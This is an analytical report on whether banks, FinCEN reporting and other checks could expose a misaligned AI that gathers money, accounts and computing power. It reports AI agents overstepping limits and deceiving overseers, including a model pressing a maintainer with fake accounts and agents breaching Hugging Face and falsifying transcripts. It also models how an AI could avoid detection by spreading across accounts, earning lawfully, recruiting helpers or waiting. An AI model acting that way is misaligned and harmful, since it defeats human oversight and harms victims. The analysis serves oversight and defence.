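The calculation leaves out a misaligned AI that already has a valid credential because a company has deployed it for ordinary work. Fraud software would probably approve that AI's purchases on the company's card, so the other checks matter more. A spending limit could block an order for unwanted servers, and a recorded purchase with no matching request could alert the company. But if the company had given the AI a broad instruction, such as to keep a website running, renting more servers might look like part of the job.

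Card networks can require credentials for card payments, but they have no control over sellers that accept stablecoins from any address. *Self-Sovereign Agent* predicts that an AI without a human identity would depend on such sellers. The proposed stablecoin rules would not require issuers to ask who is paying these sellers, so the AI would need a credential only if the seller asked for one.

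## What happens after an alert, and whether it would point to an AI

An alert would expose a misaligned AI only if it reached someone who investigated it and realized that software was running the account. If bank staff report the activity, the report enters a government database, where a law enforcement agency may or may not find it.

### From an alert to an open case

Suppose an AI has taken over the freelance designer's account, and the bank's software flags the account after it receives $14,000 from 40 strangers. The analyst might ask the customer about the money. The bank might also restrict the account, close it or file a suspicious activity report (SAR).

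A bank must not tell a customer that it has filed a SAR. According to FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), disclosure could alert suspects, discourage banks from reporting and endanger the people who file. But the bank may discuss the transactions, ask where the money came from, and say that it is closing the account over suspected fraud. According to the statement, a customer who knows the rules might still deduce that a report exists.

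An AI that read the designer's email would see the bank's question, and could answer it and start moving the money. If the bank phoned the designer instead, it might learn that the designer had never heard of the 40 clients. The secrecy rules allow the bank to ask by email or by phone.

A bank may even profit from payments it has reported, according to a 2020 BuzzFeed News investigation that drew on a large collection of suspicious activity reports (SARs). JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* explains that after filing a SAR, firms needn't manually review the customer to see whether the suspicious activity has continued.

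Once the report is in FinCEN's database, investigators may find it through one of several regular searches. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes them in *Opportunities Exist to Increase Law Enforcement Use of Bank Secrecy Act Reports* (2020). Every month, FBI software looks for reports relevant to open cases and emails them to the agents in charge. Teams of federal, state and local investigators also meet monthly to review SARs from their area. FinCEN generally sends banks requests about suspects' accounts every two weeks, and banks have 14 days to report a match.

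If a case just missed each of these dates, the waits would add up to about three months:

| Step | Longest wait |
|---|---|
| The bank files a SAR after detecting suspicious facts | 30 days |
| The local review team holds its next meeting | 31 days |
| FinCEN sends its next request to banks | 14 days |
| The banks answer | 14 days |
| Total | 89 days |

The total doesn't include the time an alert waits for an analyst, which at TD Bank could be months, or the time an investigator takes to open a case. Investigators can search the database any day, so an urgent case could move much faster. But nobody would treat the designer's account as urgent unless they already suspected something worse than unexplained income.

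The records last much longer than that. Banks must keep a copy of each SAR for five years and a customer's identifying details for five years after the account closes.

### Searches that begin with a name

Authorized users searched FinCEN's database more than 63.9 million times in fiscal 2025. About 2.5 million of these went through FinCEN's search tool, which 464 agencies can use. The other 61.4 million came from federal agencies that have the data in their own systems. That is about 13 searches for every SAR filed that year, though a search may return nothing, and the database holds many other reports.

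Most searches probably start from a known suspect. FinCEN doesn't break down the total by purpose, but the tax agency's criminal investigators searched the data in 94 per cent of their cases, and only about one in nine of their investigations began from a filing. The FBI's monthly matching also starts from open cases. An investigator looking for a misaligned AI would have no name to search for. Searching for the designer's name would bring up the right report, but only someone who already had a reason to look into the designer would do that.

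Agencies also search for new suspects. The FBI told GAO that its software reviews every report to identify possible cases, and some agencies search by keyword or type of crime. Mondaq describes a FinCEN operation that analysed more than a million cash reports and about 87,000 SARs to uncover illicit networks. Such methods could lead an investigator to an unknown AI's account if its activity resembled a familiar crime.

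It is unclear how many SARs are ever read by a person. FinCEN said in December 2019 that law enforcement agencies had reviewed at least 60 per cent of SARs, while BuzzFeed News's sources said most are never read. Both could be true, because FinCEN's system can record that an agency has viewed or downloaded a report, and an agency can download a report without anyone reading it.

Local police make little use of the database. Only 4 to 8 per cent of state and local police departments asked for a search in 2018, although almost 90 per cent of large departments had staff dedicated to financial crime, according to GAO findings cited by BuzzFeed News. This matters because a person whose identity an AI had used might well go to the local police first. GAO reports that FinCEN revised its procedures in 2025 to help identify police agencies that should have direct access.

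### Few agencies record whether a report helped

GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019) found that FinCEN and law enforcement agencies only irregularly told banks whether their reports were useful, and told relatively few banks. FinCEN then asked agencies for data on the reports' value and found that they collected it inconsistently or not at all. Congress responded by requiring the Justice Department to provide annual statistics, including how often reports contributed to arrests and convictions. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) reported that none of the agencies the department contacted supplied these statistics.

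Secrecy is part of the reason. An investigator may use a SAR to discover a suspect's bank account, then collect the account details as evidence. The prosecutor receives those details but perhaps not the SAR, so may not know that a bank's report contributed to the case.

The data have improved since then. GAO now considers its recommendations implemented, and the Justice Department's second annual report contained more statistics. FinCEN reports that in fiscal 2025 the FBI arrested 5,957 people "tied to" SARs, cash reports or similar filings, and that 2,795 such people were convicted. But a person can be tied to a report that did not affect the case.

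Without this feedback, banks can't learn from their reports the way card issuers learn from disputes. A bank that correctly reported an AI's account might never find out it was right, so its analysts could dismiss the next similar alert.

### Thirty accounts and one alert

Suppose an AI runs 30 accounts, and monitoring flags each of them with a probability of 10 per cent, independently of the others. These numbers are invented. The chance of at least one alert is

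1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96 per cent.

An AI in this position would almost certainly trigger an alert, but monitoring would flag only three of its 30 accounts on average, leaving 27 in use.

The result changes if investigators can find every account from a single alert. The AI then keeps all 30 accounts if none triggers an alert, and otherwise loses them all. The expected number of survivors is

30 × 0.9³⁰ ≈ 1.3.

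To do as well without linking the accounts, monitoring would have to flag about 96 per cent of them instead of 10 per cent.

Investigators won't always find the links. If each alert has a probability *q* of leading them to the whole group, the expected number of survivors is 27 × (1 − 0.1*q*)²⁹.

| Chance that an alert exposes the whole group | Expected surviving accounts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 27 |
| 20% | 15 |
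| 50% | 6 |
| 100% | 1.3 |

Even a 20 per cent chance of linking the accounts harms the AI more than doubling the detection rate, which would leave 24 surviving accounts if nobody linked them.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because one AI would probably run all its accounts in much the same way. If the software didn't flag one account, it probably wouldn't flag the others either. In the extreme case, it would flag either all 30 accounts or none, so the chance of any alert would be only 10 per cent.

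In a more moderate case, an AI might have an 80 per cent chance of using a style that the software classes as ordinary, which gives each account a 1 per cent chance of an alert. If the software classes its style as unusual, each account has a 46 per cent chance. The average is still 10 per cent.

| How the alerts are related | Chance of at least one alert | Survivors without linking | Survivors if one alert exposes all |
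|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 96% | 27 | 1.3 |
| Partly related | 41% | 27 | 18 |
| All or none | 10% | 27 | 27 |

Linking accounts is therefore most useful when each could be caught in a different way, for example because their banks use different software. If every bank misses the same activity, there may be no first alert to follow.

An alert also has to be escalated by an analyst before it leads to a report. If analysts escalated only one in ten of the alerts in the independent case, each account would have a 1 per cent chance of producing a report, and the chance of at least one report would fall from 96 to 26 per cent. If the bank closed one account before investigators had found the others, it would warn the AI and perhaps give it time to empty the rest.

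### Which firms can compare their evidence

A bank holding all 30 accounts could look for the links itself, but if the accounts were at 30 different banks, the bank with the alert would need to share information with the others to find them. Section 314(b) lets registered institutions share information about suspected laundering or terrorism and protects them from liability for doing so.

Banks used to hesitate to share information about fraud under Section 314(b). McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b) information sharing includes fraud* (2026) explains that guidance issued in June removed much of the doubt. A suspicion of fraud is enough to allow sharing, and firms can share information in real time, including alerts from their monitoring software. The U.S. Treasury also lists surveillance video and cyber-related data as examples of what firms can share.

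Banks may also share information about attempted transactions, and warn a bank where the suspect isn't yet a customer. A bank that turned an AI away could therefore warn the next bank it tried, so a failed attempt could make later ones harder. But banks can't tell each other that they have filed a SAR, unless they are filing it jointly.

The protection from lawsuits over sharing information covers financial institutions and their associations, according to FinCEN's *Information Sharing Under Section 314(b)*, which does not mention cloud providers or AI developers. SAR secrecy doesn't prevent a bank from discussing a customer's transactions with a cloud provider, as long as it doesn't reveal a report. But the bank would lack the protection it has when it talks to another registered bank, and privacy laws might forbid the conversation.

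If an AI earned its money honestly, satisfied its clients and paid its bills, the only suspicious thing about it might be that nobody seemed to be in charge. That is not obviously money laundering, terrorism or fraud, so even banks might not have legal protection for discussing it with each other. Investigators also need credible evidence of laundering or terrorism before they can ask FinCEN to send a name to banks.

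Information crosses borders more slowly than money. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN sent 539 requests to foreign financial intelligence units, about one for every 8,900 SARs, and volunteered information to them 359 times. An AI's accounts in different countries would be hard to link unless one of them had already attracted serious attention.

### A hundred reports among 4.8 million

Suppose banks report some accounts run by misaligned AIs, without knowing that AIs run them. FinCEN could use software to search all the SARs for these reports. The example below takes the real figure of 4.8 million SARs in a year and assumes that 100 of them concern a misaligned AI, and that the software flags 90 per cent of those 100 and 1 per cent of the rest.

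| | Concern a misaligned AI | Concern something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 47,999 | 48,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 4,751,901 | 4,751,911 |
| All SARs | 100 | 4,799,900 | 4,800,000 |

Of the 48,089 reports the software flags, it is right about 90, a precision of roughly 0.2 per cent. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one in 53,000 innocent reports, instead of one in 100.

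Poor precision may be tolerable if the target matters enough. At 1,600 reports per analyst per year, the rate assumed earlier for bank alerts, 30 analysts could review all the flagged reports in a year. A government that believed there were 90 misaligned AIs to find would probably consider that cheap. The expense would be much harder to justify for a danger that might account for only one report, or none.

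Thomson Reuters expects banks' own AI agents to increase SAR filings dramatically. If filings doubled and still included only 100 on misaligned AIs, precision would halve to about 0.09 per cent. Thomson Reuters also estimates that continuing and amended reports add about 20 per cent to the official count, so there are already more filings than the table assumes.

### Telling an AI from a person

The harder problem for those 30 analysts would be recognizing an AI when they saw one. A SAR on the designer's account would describe a person whose income had suddenly risen and who had started renting computing power. Several explanations would fit:

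| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| The designer has a new business | Invoices and finished work | The designer and the clients |
| A thief controls the account | The designer doesn't recognize the payments | The designer |
| The designer told an AI agent to earn money | Instructions to the agent | The designer and the AI provider |
| An AI is acting without permission | Records of the AI's actions, with no instruction that explains them | The AI's developer or whoever runs its servers |

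The bank has little of this evidence. It could probably rule out the new business as the explanation by phoning the designer, but a denial would be consistent with either a thief or an AI. An analyst would naturally suspect a thief, just as the ROME team first assumed its firewall alerts were an ordinary security problem.

Investigators can recognize an AI if they have detailed enough records. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring software, which uses AI to pick out important signals, detected the July break-in by connecting several such signals. The company then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and concluded that an autonomous system had carried out the whole attack. A bank would have far fewer records, perhaps a few dozen payments and a list of logins.

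Even with those records, Hugging Face could not tell which model was responsible, or whether it was a company's hosted model or one that anyone can download and run. It described the incident as an attack by an unknown party and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI identified its own models as responsible five days after the public disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive then said the company strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

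Hugging Face's public disclosure apparently alerted OpenAI, but a bank's suspicious activity report (SAR) would not have done so. Banks file SARs with the government in secret, so an AI developer wouldn't hear of one and wouldn't know to check its own logs. FinCEN or the FBI could contact the developer, but first they would have to suspect that an AI was involved and work out whose it was.

### What a second firm's evidence could add

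A cloud provider or AI developer might supply the missing evidence. Suppose the bank's report passes the screen described above, and the cloud provider runs its own check, which also flags 90 per cent of misaligned AIs and 1 per cent of everyone else. If the two checks' errors were independent, 81 of the 90 AIs would remain, with about 480 false alarms instead of 47,999. Precision would rise from 0.2 to about 14 per cent. A third independent check of the same quality, by an AI developer, would raise it to about 94 per cent.

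The errors would not really be independent, because a start-up that runs AI agents around the clock might look strange to both the bank and the cloud provider. If the second check also flagged 20 per cent of the bank's false alarms, about 9,600 false alarms would remain and precision would be only 0.8 per cent. The provider's evidence would help most if it concerned something the bank couldn't see, such as whether any person had given the AI its instructions.

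The firms would also have to know that they were discussing the same customer. Matching the cloud provider's invoice to the bank's record of the payment would help. The legal obstacles are harder to remove. Congress or FinCEN would have to decide whether cloud providers and AI developers could join a protected exchange of information, and what level of suspicion would justify using it. Anthropic already shares technical indicators, but they are meant to fight the copying of its models.

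### A reporting category for suspected AI activity

A reporting category for suspected autonomous activity would give bank staff a way to record their suspicions and give investigators something to search for. FinCEN can create a category simply by publishing an alert that describes a type of crime and asks banks to include a key term in any report about it. When FinCEN (2026) warned about student aid fraud in July, for example, it asked banks to put "FIN-2026-FSAFRAUD" in one of the form's fields and in the written description.

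These terms let FinCEN study a type of crime across many banks. In January 2023, it introduced one for human smuggling on the southwest border. Orrick's *FinCEN analysis finds financial institutions flagged $4.9B in suspected human smuggling activity* (2026) states that FinCEN later identified 67,540 reports linked to suspected human smuggling over three years, and that the annual number fell by 62 per cent between 2024 and 2025.

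FinCEN's public list, last updated in July 2026, has no such term for AI agents or autonomous activity. The list has more than 80 entries, some as narrow as human trafficking during the 2026 World Cup and fraud against child nutrition programmes in Minnesota. The closest entry is a November 2024 term for fraud that uses deepfakes. A bank might use that term if an AI opened an account with a fake face, but investigators would then expect to find a human fraudster.

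FinCEN's alerts since July don't appear to have filled the gap. One from September concerns scam centres. EconoTimes' *FinCEN Cites $8 Billion in Potentially Suspicious Payment Flows* reports that another, from 30 October, covers cross-border transfers directed by "foreign agents". The term does not refer to AI agents. Arnold's call for the FATF to address autonomous AI agents suggests that the international standards also lack a category for them.

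A key term would not improve precision much by itself. Suppose banks put the term in 10,000 reports a year, roughly as many as they linked to human smuggling in 2025, including 50 of the 100 reports on misaligned AIs. Precision would be 0.5 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent for the imaginary screen, and investigators who searched for the term would miss the other 50. Most of the 10,000 reports would probably concern legitimate agents that behaved unusually or criminals using AI tools. But if investigators could compare those reports with the kind of independent check by a cloud provider described above, about 145 reports would remain, including 45 of the 50 on misaligned AIs, and precision would rise to 31 per cent.

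The greater benefit may come from the alert that introduces the term. FinCEN's alerts usually list warning signs, and bank staff who had read such a list would at least consider whether an AI was involved when a customer's explanation didn't fit. They might also ask the customer different questions or insist on a phone call.

There is political support for fewer reports. Financial Services Perspectives says FinCEN now aims to reduce low-value reporting, and quotes the chairman of the House subcommittee that oversees FinCEN calling the reporting system "a bloated surveillance machine". A new category for something no bank has knowingly seen would be easy to criticise. But FinCEN added seven entries to its list in the first seven months of 2026, so it could create one quickly if a real case justified it.

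## Is resource gathering the most visible stage?

A new category for bank reports would help only if misaligned AIs' dealings with banks made staff suspicious. That would depend on how the AIs got their money, accounts and computing power, since some methods anger a victim within hours and others leave everyone involved satisfied.

### Four ways to get resources

An AI that steals money encounters most of the controls at banks and payment firms. The victim is the person most likely to notice the theft, but would report it without identifying the thief as an AI.

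An AI that earns money lawfully has to get past an identity check to open an account, and perhaps a payment processor's checks on merchants. After that, nobody has a reason to complain, so the firm that opens the account probably has the best chance of noticing anything wrong.

A person who helps the AI can pass the identity check with genuine documents. That helper is then the most likely witness. A helper the AI has deceived may grow suspicious of the work, while a willing helper who gets paid has a reason to keep quiet. The helper's bank could also notice income that doesn't fit the customer's profile.

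An AI that uses computing power it can already reach buys nothing, so no bank or seller has anything to check. The developer's security staff would have to notice the activity, as the ROME team did after its firewall alerts. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start small autonomous deployments without humans knowing.

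| Route | Financial or identity checks it meets | Likeliest witness |
|---|---|---|
| Theft and fraud | Payment scoring, account monitoring, tracing | The victim |
| Lawful earning | Account opening, checks on merchants | The firm that opens the account |
| Help from a person | The helper's own checks, which are genuine | The helper |
| Computing power within reach | None | The developer's security staff |

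An AI that wanted to avoid notice could choose among these routes. For illustration, assume that someone notices theft 90 per cent of the time, computing power taken from the developer 40 per cent, a human helper's involvement 30 per cent and lawful earning 5 per cent. If AIs chose a route at random, someone would notice about 41 per cent of them. If they all chose lawful earning, someone would notice 5 per cent. Strong controls on theft would still be useful then, because they would push AIs towards slower ways of making money, but they would expose very few AIs.

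### North Korea's remote workers

Thousands of North Koreans have worked for foreign companies as remote IT workers under other people's names, despite US and UN sanctions meant to stop North Korea from earning money abroad. They are the closest human comparison to an AI that earns wages, because they can do the work but have no identity that an employer would accept. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* puts their revenue at nearly $800 million in 2024.

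The largest case in the Justice Department's *Fourteen North Korean Nationals Indicted* involved two companies, run from China and Russia, that employed at least 130 workers and made at least $88 million in about six years. That is roughly $9,400 a month per worker, close to the $10,000 that managers demanded from some of them, although the $88 million includes money from extortion. Some American employers kept these workers for years and paid them hundreds of thousands of dollars.

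Other groups made less money but got into a surprising number of companies. An Arizona woman helped workers get jobs at more than 300 companies, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). Details of the three groups below come from Justice Department announcements in June 2025, November 2025 and October 2026. Some are allegations that no court has tested.

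| Where prosecutors brought charges | Period | US companies | Revenue | Average per company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | About 2021 to October 2024 | Over 100 | Over $5 million | $50,000 |
| Florida | June 2020 to August 2024 | Over 64 | Over $943,000 | $15,000 |
| Ohio | 2019 to about July 2025 | Over 70 | About $3 million | $43,000 |

Each company saw payments that would be unremarkable for one contractor. Only someone who could compare employers would have seen a group.

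Banks held accounts for these groups too. In the Massachusetts case, two American helpers set up companies with no employees or operations, and the companies' accounts received millions of dollars, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. When investigators seized 29 accounts, they found only tens of thousands of dollars, less than 2 per cent of the group's revenue. A judge later ordered the two men to forfeit $600,000 they had received for their help. In the $88 million case, the Justice Department lists seizures totalling about $2.3 million, or 2.6 per cent, near the top of the published range of interdiction rates.

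It is harder to establish what exposed the workers. The 2024 and 2025 announcements describe arrests, searches and seizures without identifying the first clue. But in the October 2026 announcement, an FBI official calls close coordination with private companies "central" to an operation that searched or otherwise targeted more than 40 homes in Texas. The Justice Department adds that the security firm CrowdStrike had been monitoring its customers' networks for signs of these workers. CBS News' *North Korea duped U.S. companies in tech-worker scheme to fund weapons program* reports that a routine hire at a Houston technology firm led to the discovery of another alleged scheme.

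This evidence points to employers and their security contractors more than to banks. It isn't conclusive, because a bank's suspicious activity report could have started any of these cases. Those reports are secret, and prosecutors wouldn't normally mention one in a press release.

The number of companies that hired a group's workers gives a rough idea of how rarely an employer exposed the whole group. If every company was equally likely to expose the group, an average of 100 companies before exposure would imply a chance of about 1 per cent each. Prosecutors probably publicize the bigger groups, so the typical chance may be higher. Even so, many employers must have missed visible signs of fraud. Some of the fake firms that vouched for the workers had websites that listed home addresses as offices and contained passages of nonsense.

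### Where the comparison with an AI fails

North Korea's government protects the workers by organizing the work. Eight of the people charged in the Massachusetts case were still at large in April 2026. An AI would have no country that refused to extradite it, and anyone who found the servers it ran on could switch them off. It would also start without an employer to train it in the scheme and share what had worked for thousands of colleagues.

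The workers also depend on people who can appear in person and provide an address. Two of the three men who pleaded guilty in Georgia in November 2025 had taken drug tests for workers overseas, and all three had lent their own identities. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*, describes an FBI warning that North Koreans now pay Americans to appear on camera and give fingerprints, and look for people in financial trouble. An AI might need the same kinds of help for a salaried job, but much less for small freelance tasks.

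Helpers were cheap and kept quiet. One of the three men in Georgia, a serving soldier, received at least $51,397, but the other two got about $3,450 and $4,500, and their arrangement lasted more than three years. In Massachusetts, six helpers shared at least $696,000, about 14 per cent of the group's revenue. An AI's need for a human partner is therefore a weaker safeguard than it appears, since people will apparently take serious legal risks for a few thousand dollars. The helpers were easier to punish than the workers, and two received sentences of 108 and 92 months.

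In other ways an AI would be harder to catch. The workers had to send most of their wages abroad, and a businessman in Vietnam converted about $2.5 million into cryptocurrency for North Koreans over two years. But an AI could spend its money on servers in the country where it earned it. Sanctions also made the workers' wages illegal, which gave the FBI a reason to pursue the workers and CrowdStrike a recognizable threat to look for. No law makes it a crime for software to earn money, and security firms have no records of past cases.

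Wage earners without acceptable identities lasted for years while dealing with dozens of employers and some banks, so an AI that did good work could plausibly last as long. The comparison doesn't show that an AI would find the necessary helpers without a state's support.

### Two AI incidents in July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking test 122 times on several models (*Incident Report*, 2026). Staff gave the models internet access and turned off some safety filters. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

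In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It made fake accounts and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. SC World's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that a student in Texas had warned the maintainer.

The activity began on 25 July. AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped the tests within an hour of the alert. AISI acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

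No bank or payment firm was involved in the discovery, and the identity checks that were present didn't help. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with six providers of domain-name and tunnelling services, which help make a computer reachable from the internet, despite tests meant to keep software out. GitHub, which hosted the targeted project, suspended the account Mythos 5 had created, according to the law firm Lowenstein. AISI had notified GitHub, so the investigation probably led to the suspension.

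OpenAI's agents caused more damage when they broke into Hugging Face, also during a hacking test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI published a technical report that shows how many warnings came before anyone understood what was happening:

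| Date in 2026 | What someone noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | In early July, the leaders of incident response still didn't know the board's significance |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning of the research network | Staff traced it to a hacking test and let the test continue |
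| 5 July | An outage revealed that agents had taken over internal software | Staff took the software offline, fixed flaws and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had detected a break-in | OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of internal access roles | Staff investigated and began stopping the tests |

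The agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's machines on 11 July. OpenAI connected its own alert with the break-in on 20 July, when staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that its attacker had taken them. The public announcement alone had not led OpenAI to suspect its models. The two companies had to compare evidence, and a bank and an AI developer currently have no routine way to do that.

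The 19 July alert, which OpenAI describes as "identity-related", concerned what programs were allowed to do inside the company's systems. No financial control or customer identity check appears in the sequence.

Even so, the agents acquired several kinds of resources. They used other people's accounts, ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took over a machine that another company's customer was renting. They also created new network equipment in OpenAI's cloud account, which would have looked to the provider like an established customer adding to its order. An AI can evidently collect accounts and computing power without applying for them.

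The agents in these incidents were trying to pass a test and never tried to make or spend money, so the incidents don't show that financial controls failed. According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack on Hugging Face seemed mainly intended to discover how the test was scored. An AI that needed to pay for servers for months would have met checks that these agents had no reason to encounter.

### How the other stages compare

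The tripwire argument assumes that resource gathering is easier to see than the other stages of a plan. The two incidents provide some evidence on this because they involved planning, persuasion and intrusion.

| Stage | Who could notice | What happened in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The developer | OpenAI's agents discussed their plans in writing, but nobody intervened in time |
| Persuasion | The person approached | A student and a maintainer recognized malicious code |
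| Resource gathering | Banks, sellers, account providers, victims | Sign-up checks at six providers raised no reported alarm |
| Intrusion | Security staff at the target or the developer | Hugging Face detected the break-in within days |
| Open action | Almost everyone | Neither incident reached this stage |

Planning can be visible even though it happens inside the AI, because many current models write out their reasoning. OpenAI's agents also sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Their main message board was active for about three days before the attack on Hugging Face began, so a developer reading it would have had an earlier warning than any bank could provide. OpenAI says the guardrails on its public products would have judged the activity unsafe, and it plans to monitor its models' written reasoning more closely.

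Those records are useful only to the extent that the developer can access them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. An AI running on servers it had rented could hide its reasoning from its developer altogether. A seller or a bank might then be the only outsider with any view of the AI.

Persuasion always has at least one witness, the person being persuaded. The student and the maintainer were well placed to notice because they could inspect the code that someone was urging them to accept. A lonely or indebted person offered easy work has much less to inspect. The example of North Korea's helpers suggests that some people would accept such an offer and tell nobody.

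Fewer outsiders see an intrusion than see an AI paying for servers, but they are better equipped to detect it. Companies employ people to look for break-ins, and a machine can record thousands of actions in a weekend. Such records let Hugging Face recognize an AI agent, while a bank would have only a short list of payments.

People disagree about how visible resource gathering is partly because they draw the line between stages differently. If breaking into a server counts as obtaining computing power, then Hugging Face caught an AI gathering resources, and the claim that this stage is exposed looks much stronger. But security software detected the break-in, so the case is not evidence that anti-money-laundering controls would expose such an AI.

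Open action, such as a public attack or an attempt to disable equipment people depend on, would be the easiest stage to notice and the worst one at which to find out. A warning is useful only to the extent that someone notices it, understands it and can still prevent harm:

value of a warning = chance noticed × chance understood × share of harm still preventable.

The following numbers are invented, but they show what the ranking depends on. Theft of money might score 90 per cent for being noticed, 10 per cent for being recognized as the work of an AI and 90 per cent for harm still preventable, which multiply to 8 per cent. An intrusion that scored 60, 60 and 70 per cent would come to 25 per cent. If banks learned to recognize an AI in half of the thefts they noticed, theft would rise to about 41 per cent and overtake intrusion. Better recognition matters more in this example than better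 detection, because most thefts are already noticed.

### Witnesses, records and victims

Supporters of the tripwire argument can point out that no other early stage involves so many outsiders. An AI that planned in secret might still need a bank, a payment processor, several clients and a cloud provider. Those firms keep records that the AI can't delete, and if it steals, its victims will want their money back.

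The case of North Korea's workers tests the first part of this. The Massachusetts group dealt with over 100 employers, used the identities of more than 80 people and needed at least six American helpers, yet it operated for more than three years. More witnesses don't help much if each sees an ordinary transaction. If one organization had been able to compare the employers' records, the same address receiving computers for several unrelated workers would have been a strong clue.

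The permanent records were more useful. Prosecutors could reconstruct which companies had paid which accounts, and the court filings list front companies and helpers going back years. This is good evidence that records help once an investigation has begun. They would also help investigate an AI, perhaps by revealing undiscovered servers it had paid for.

The employers in the Massachusetts case lost at least $3 million, including the cost of lawyers and of cleaning up their computer networks. Many of those costs would have arisen only after the employers discovered the fraud. Until then, a company that was getting acceptable work had little reason to complain. The people whose names the workers used had more reason to complain, but they could do so only if they found out.

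The opposing case is that gathering resources looks like ordinary commerce or ordinary crime. An AI that looks like a good customer may attract no attention. One that looks like a thief will attract attention, and a bank may close its account and report it. If the bank mistakes the AI for a human criminal, it can still take those steps, but the mistake delays recognition that the account belongs to an AI.

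Looking like a criminal could even help expose an AI, because investigators who searched for the culprit might find a rented server with nobody in charge of it. But few investigations of small thefts go that far. Resource gathering is therefore plausibly the most visible stage for an AI that steals large sums or buys computing power through many accounts. For an AI that earns modest sums honestly, planning and intrusion both seem easier to detect, provided that its developer is monitoring it.

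### Would a capable AI wait?

A capable AI might foresee all this and do nothing suspicious until it could succeed. Two of the North Koreans charged in Georgia in 2025 waited in a similar way, though they may not have planned to steal from the start. Companies hired them as developers in about December 2020 and May 2021, saw them doing their jobs, and came to trust them. They stole cryptocurrency worth more than $900,000 in February and March 2022, nine to fifteen months after starting work.

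Waiting has a cost for an AI, because its developer may retrain or replace it. Let *p* be its chance of success if it acts now, *q* its chance if it waits, and *s* the chance that it survives the wait with its goal and opportunity intact. If a failed attempt would end its prospects, it does better to wait only when

*s* × *q* > *p*.

An AI with a 10 per cent chance of succeeding now and a 60 per cent chance later should wait if its chance of surviving until then is above one in six. Developers who replace their models every few months lower that chance, which makes early and clumsy attempts more likely. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible and of models derived from it.

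The calculation changes if failure costs nothing. The AI can then try now and again later, and its overall chance is

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *s* × *q*.

If *s* is 50 per cent, that comes to 37 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for waiting. An AI has little reason to wait unless failure would set it back enough to make waiting sensible, and in that case the checks are a real deterrent. This is a problem for sceptics of the checks, who argue that failed attempts set an AI back so little that it can keep trying. Some of them would add that a capable AI would wait to avoid being caught, which conflicts with that argument.

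A sceptic could reply that the AI would begin with small, lawful steps and postpone theft because theft is much riskier. That is probably the most troubling version for banks. The AI might also use the delay to become trusted. If a company gave it a budget and a payment card for ordinary work, it could acquire resources without a separate gathering stage.

In the July incidents, some very capable models did not wait. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognized it was outside their assigned tasks. But those agents were trying to pass a test that would soon end, so waiting would have gained them nothing. Their behaviour is weak evidence of how a model with a goal it could pursue over years would act.

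### Warnings from less capable systems

Even if the most capable AIs waited, weaker or less patient ones might fail first and put people on their guard. Failures have already had this effect to some extent. AISI says its incident was the first time it had seen risks from autonomy and deception so clearly in the real world without specific prompting, and it is now building monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. OpenAI has also tightened its controls.

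The Hugging Face incident gives less reason to expect people to learn quickly. OpenAI had at least three warnings before the break-in, and the one on 5 July revealed a serious compromise. Staff treated it as a set of technical flaws to fix, and the hacking tests were running again two days later. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that "the common failure" in these and similar incidents was a lack of monitoring. Several AI companies and a specialist government institute had made that mistake within a few months of each other.

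The more often misaligned AIs fail, the more likely it is that someone will eventually understand one of the failures, just as an AI with more accounts is more likely to be exposed. But repeated failures may also make the remaining misaligned models harder to spot, because if developers correct only the behaviour they notice, the models that remain will be the ones that behave less conspicuously. North Korea's workers adapted in a similar way. The Justice Department reports that they increasingly recruited Americans to help as companies and the police got better at detecting them.

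A warning also has to reach the people who could use it. From the July incidents, AI developers learned about isolating their tests, and software maintainers learned to be wary of strangers' code. Banks learned almost nothing about what to look for, because no money changed hands. A developer that caught a model trying to open a payment account or hire a helper would have the kind of example banks lack, but it has no duty to share it with them.
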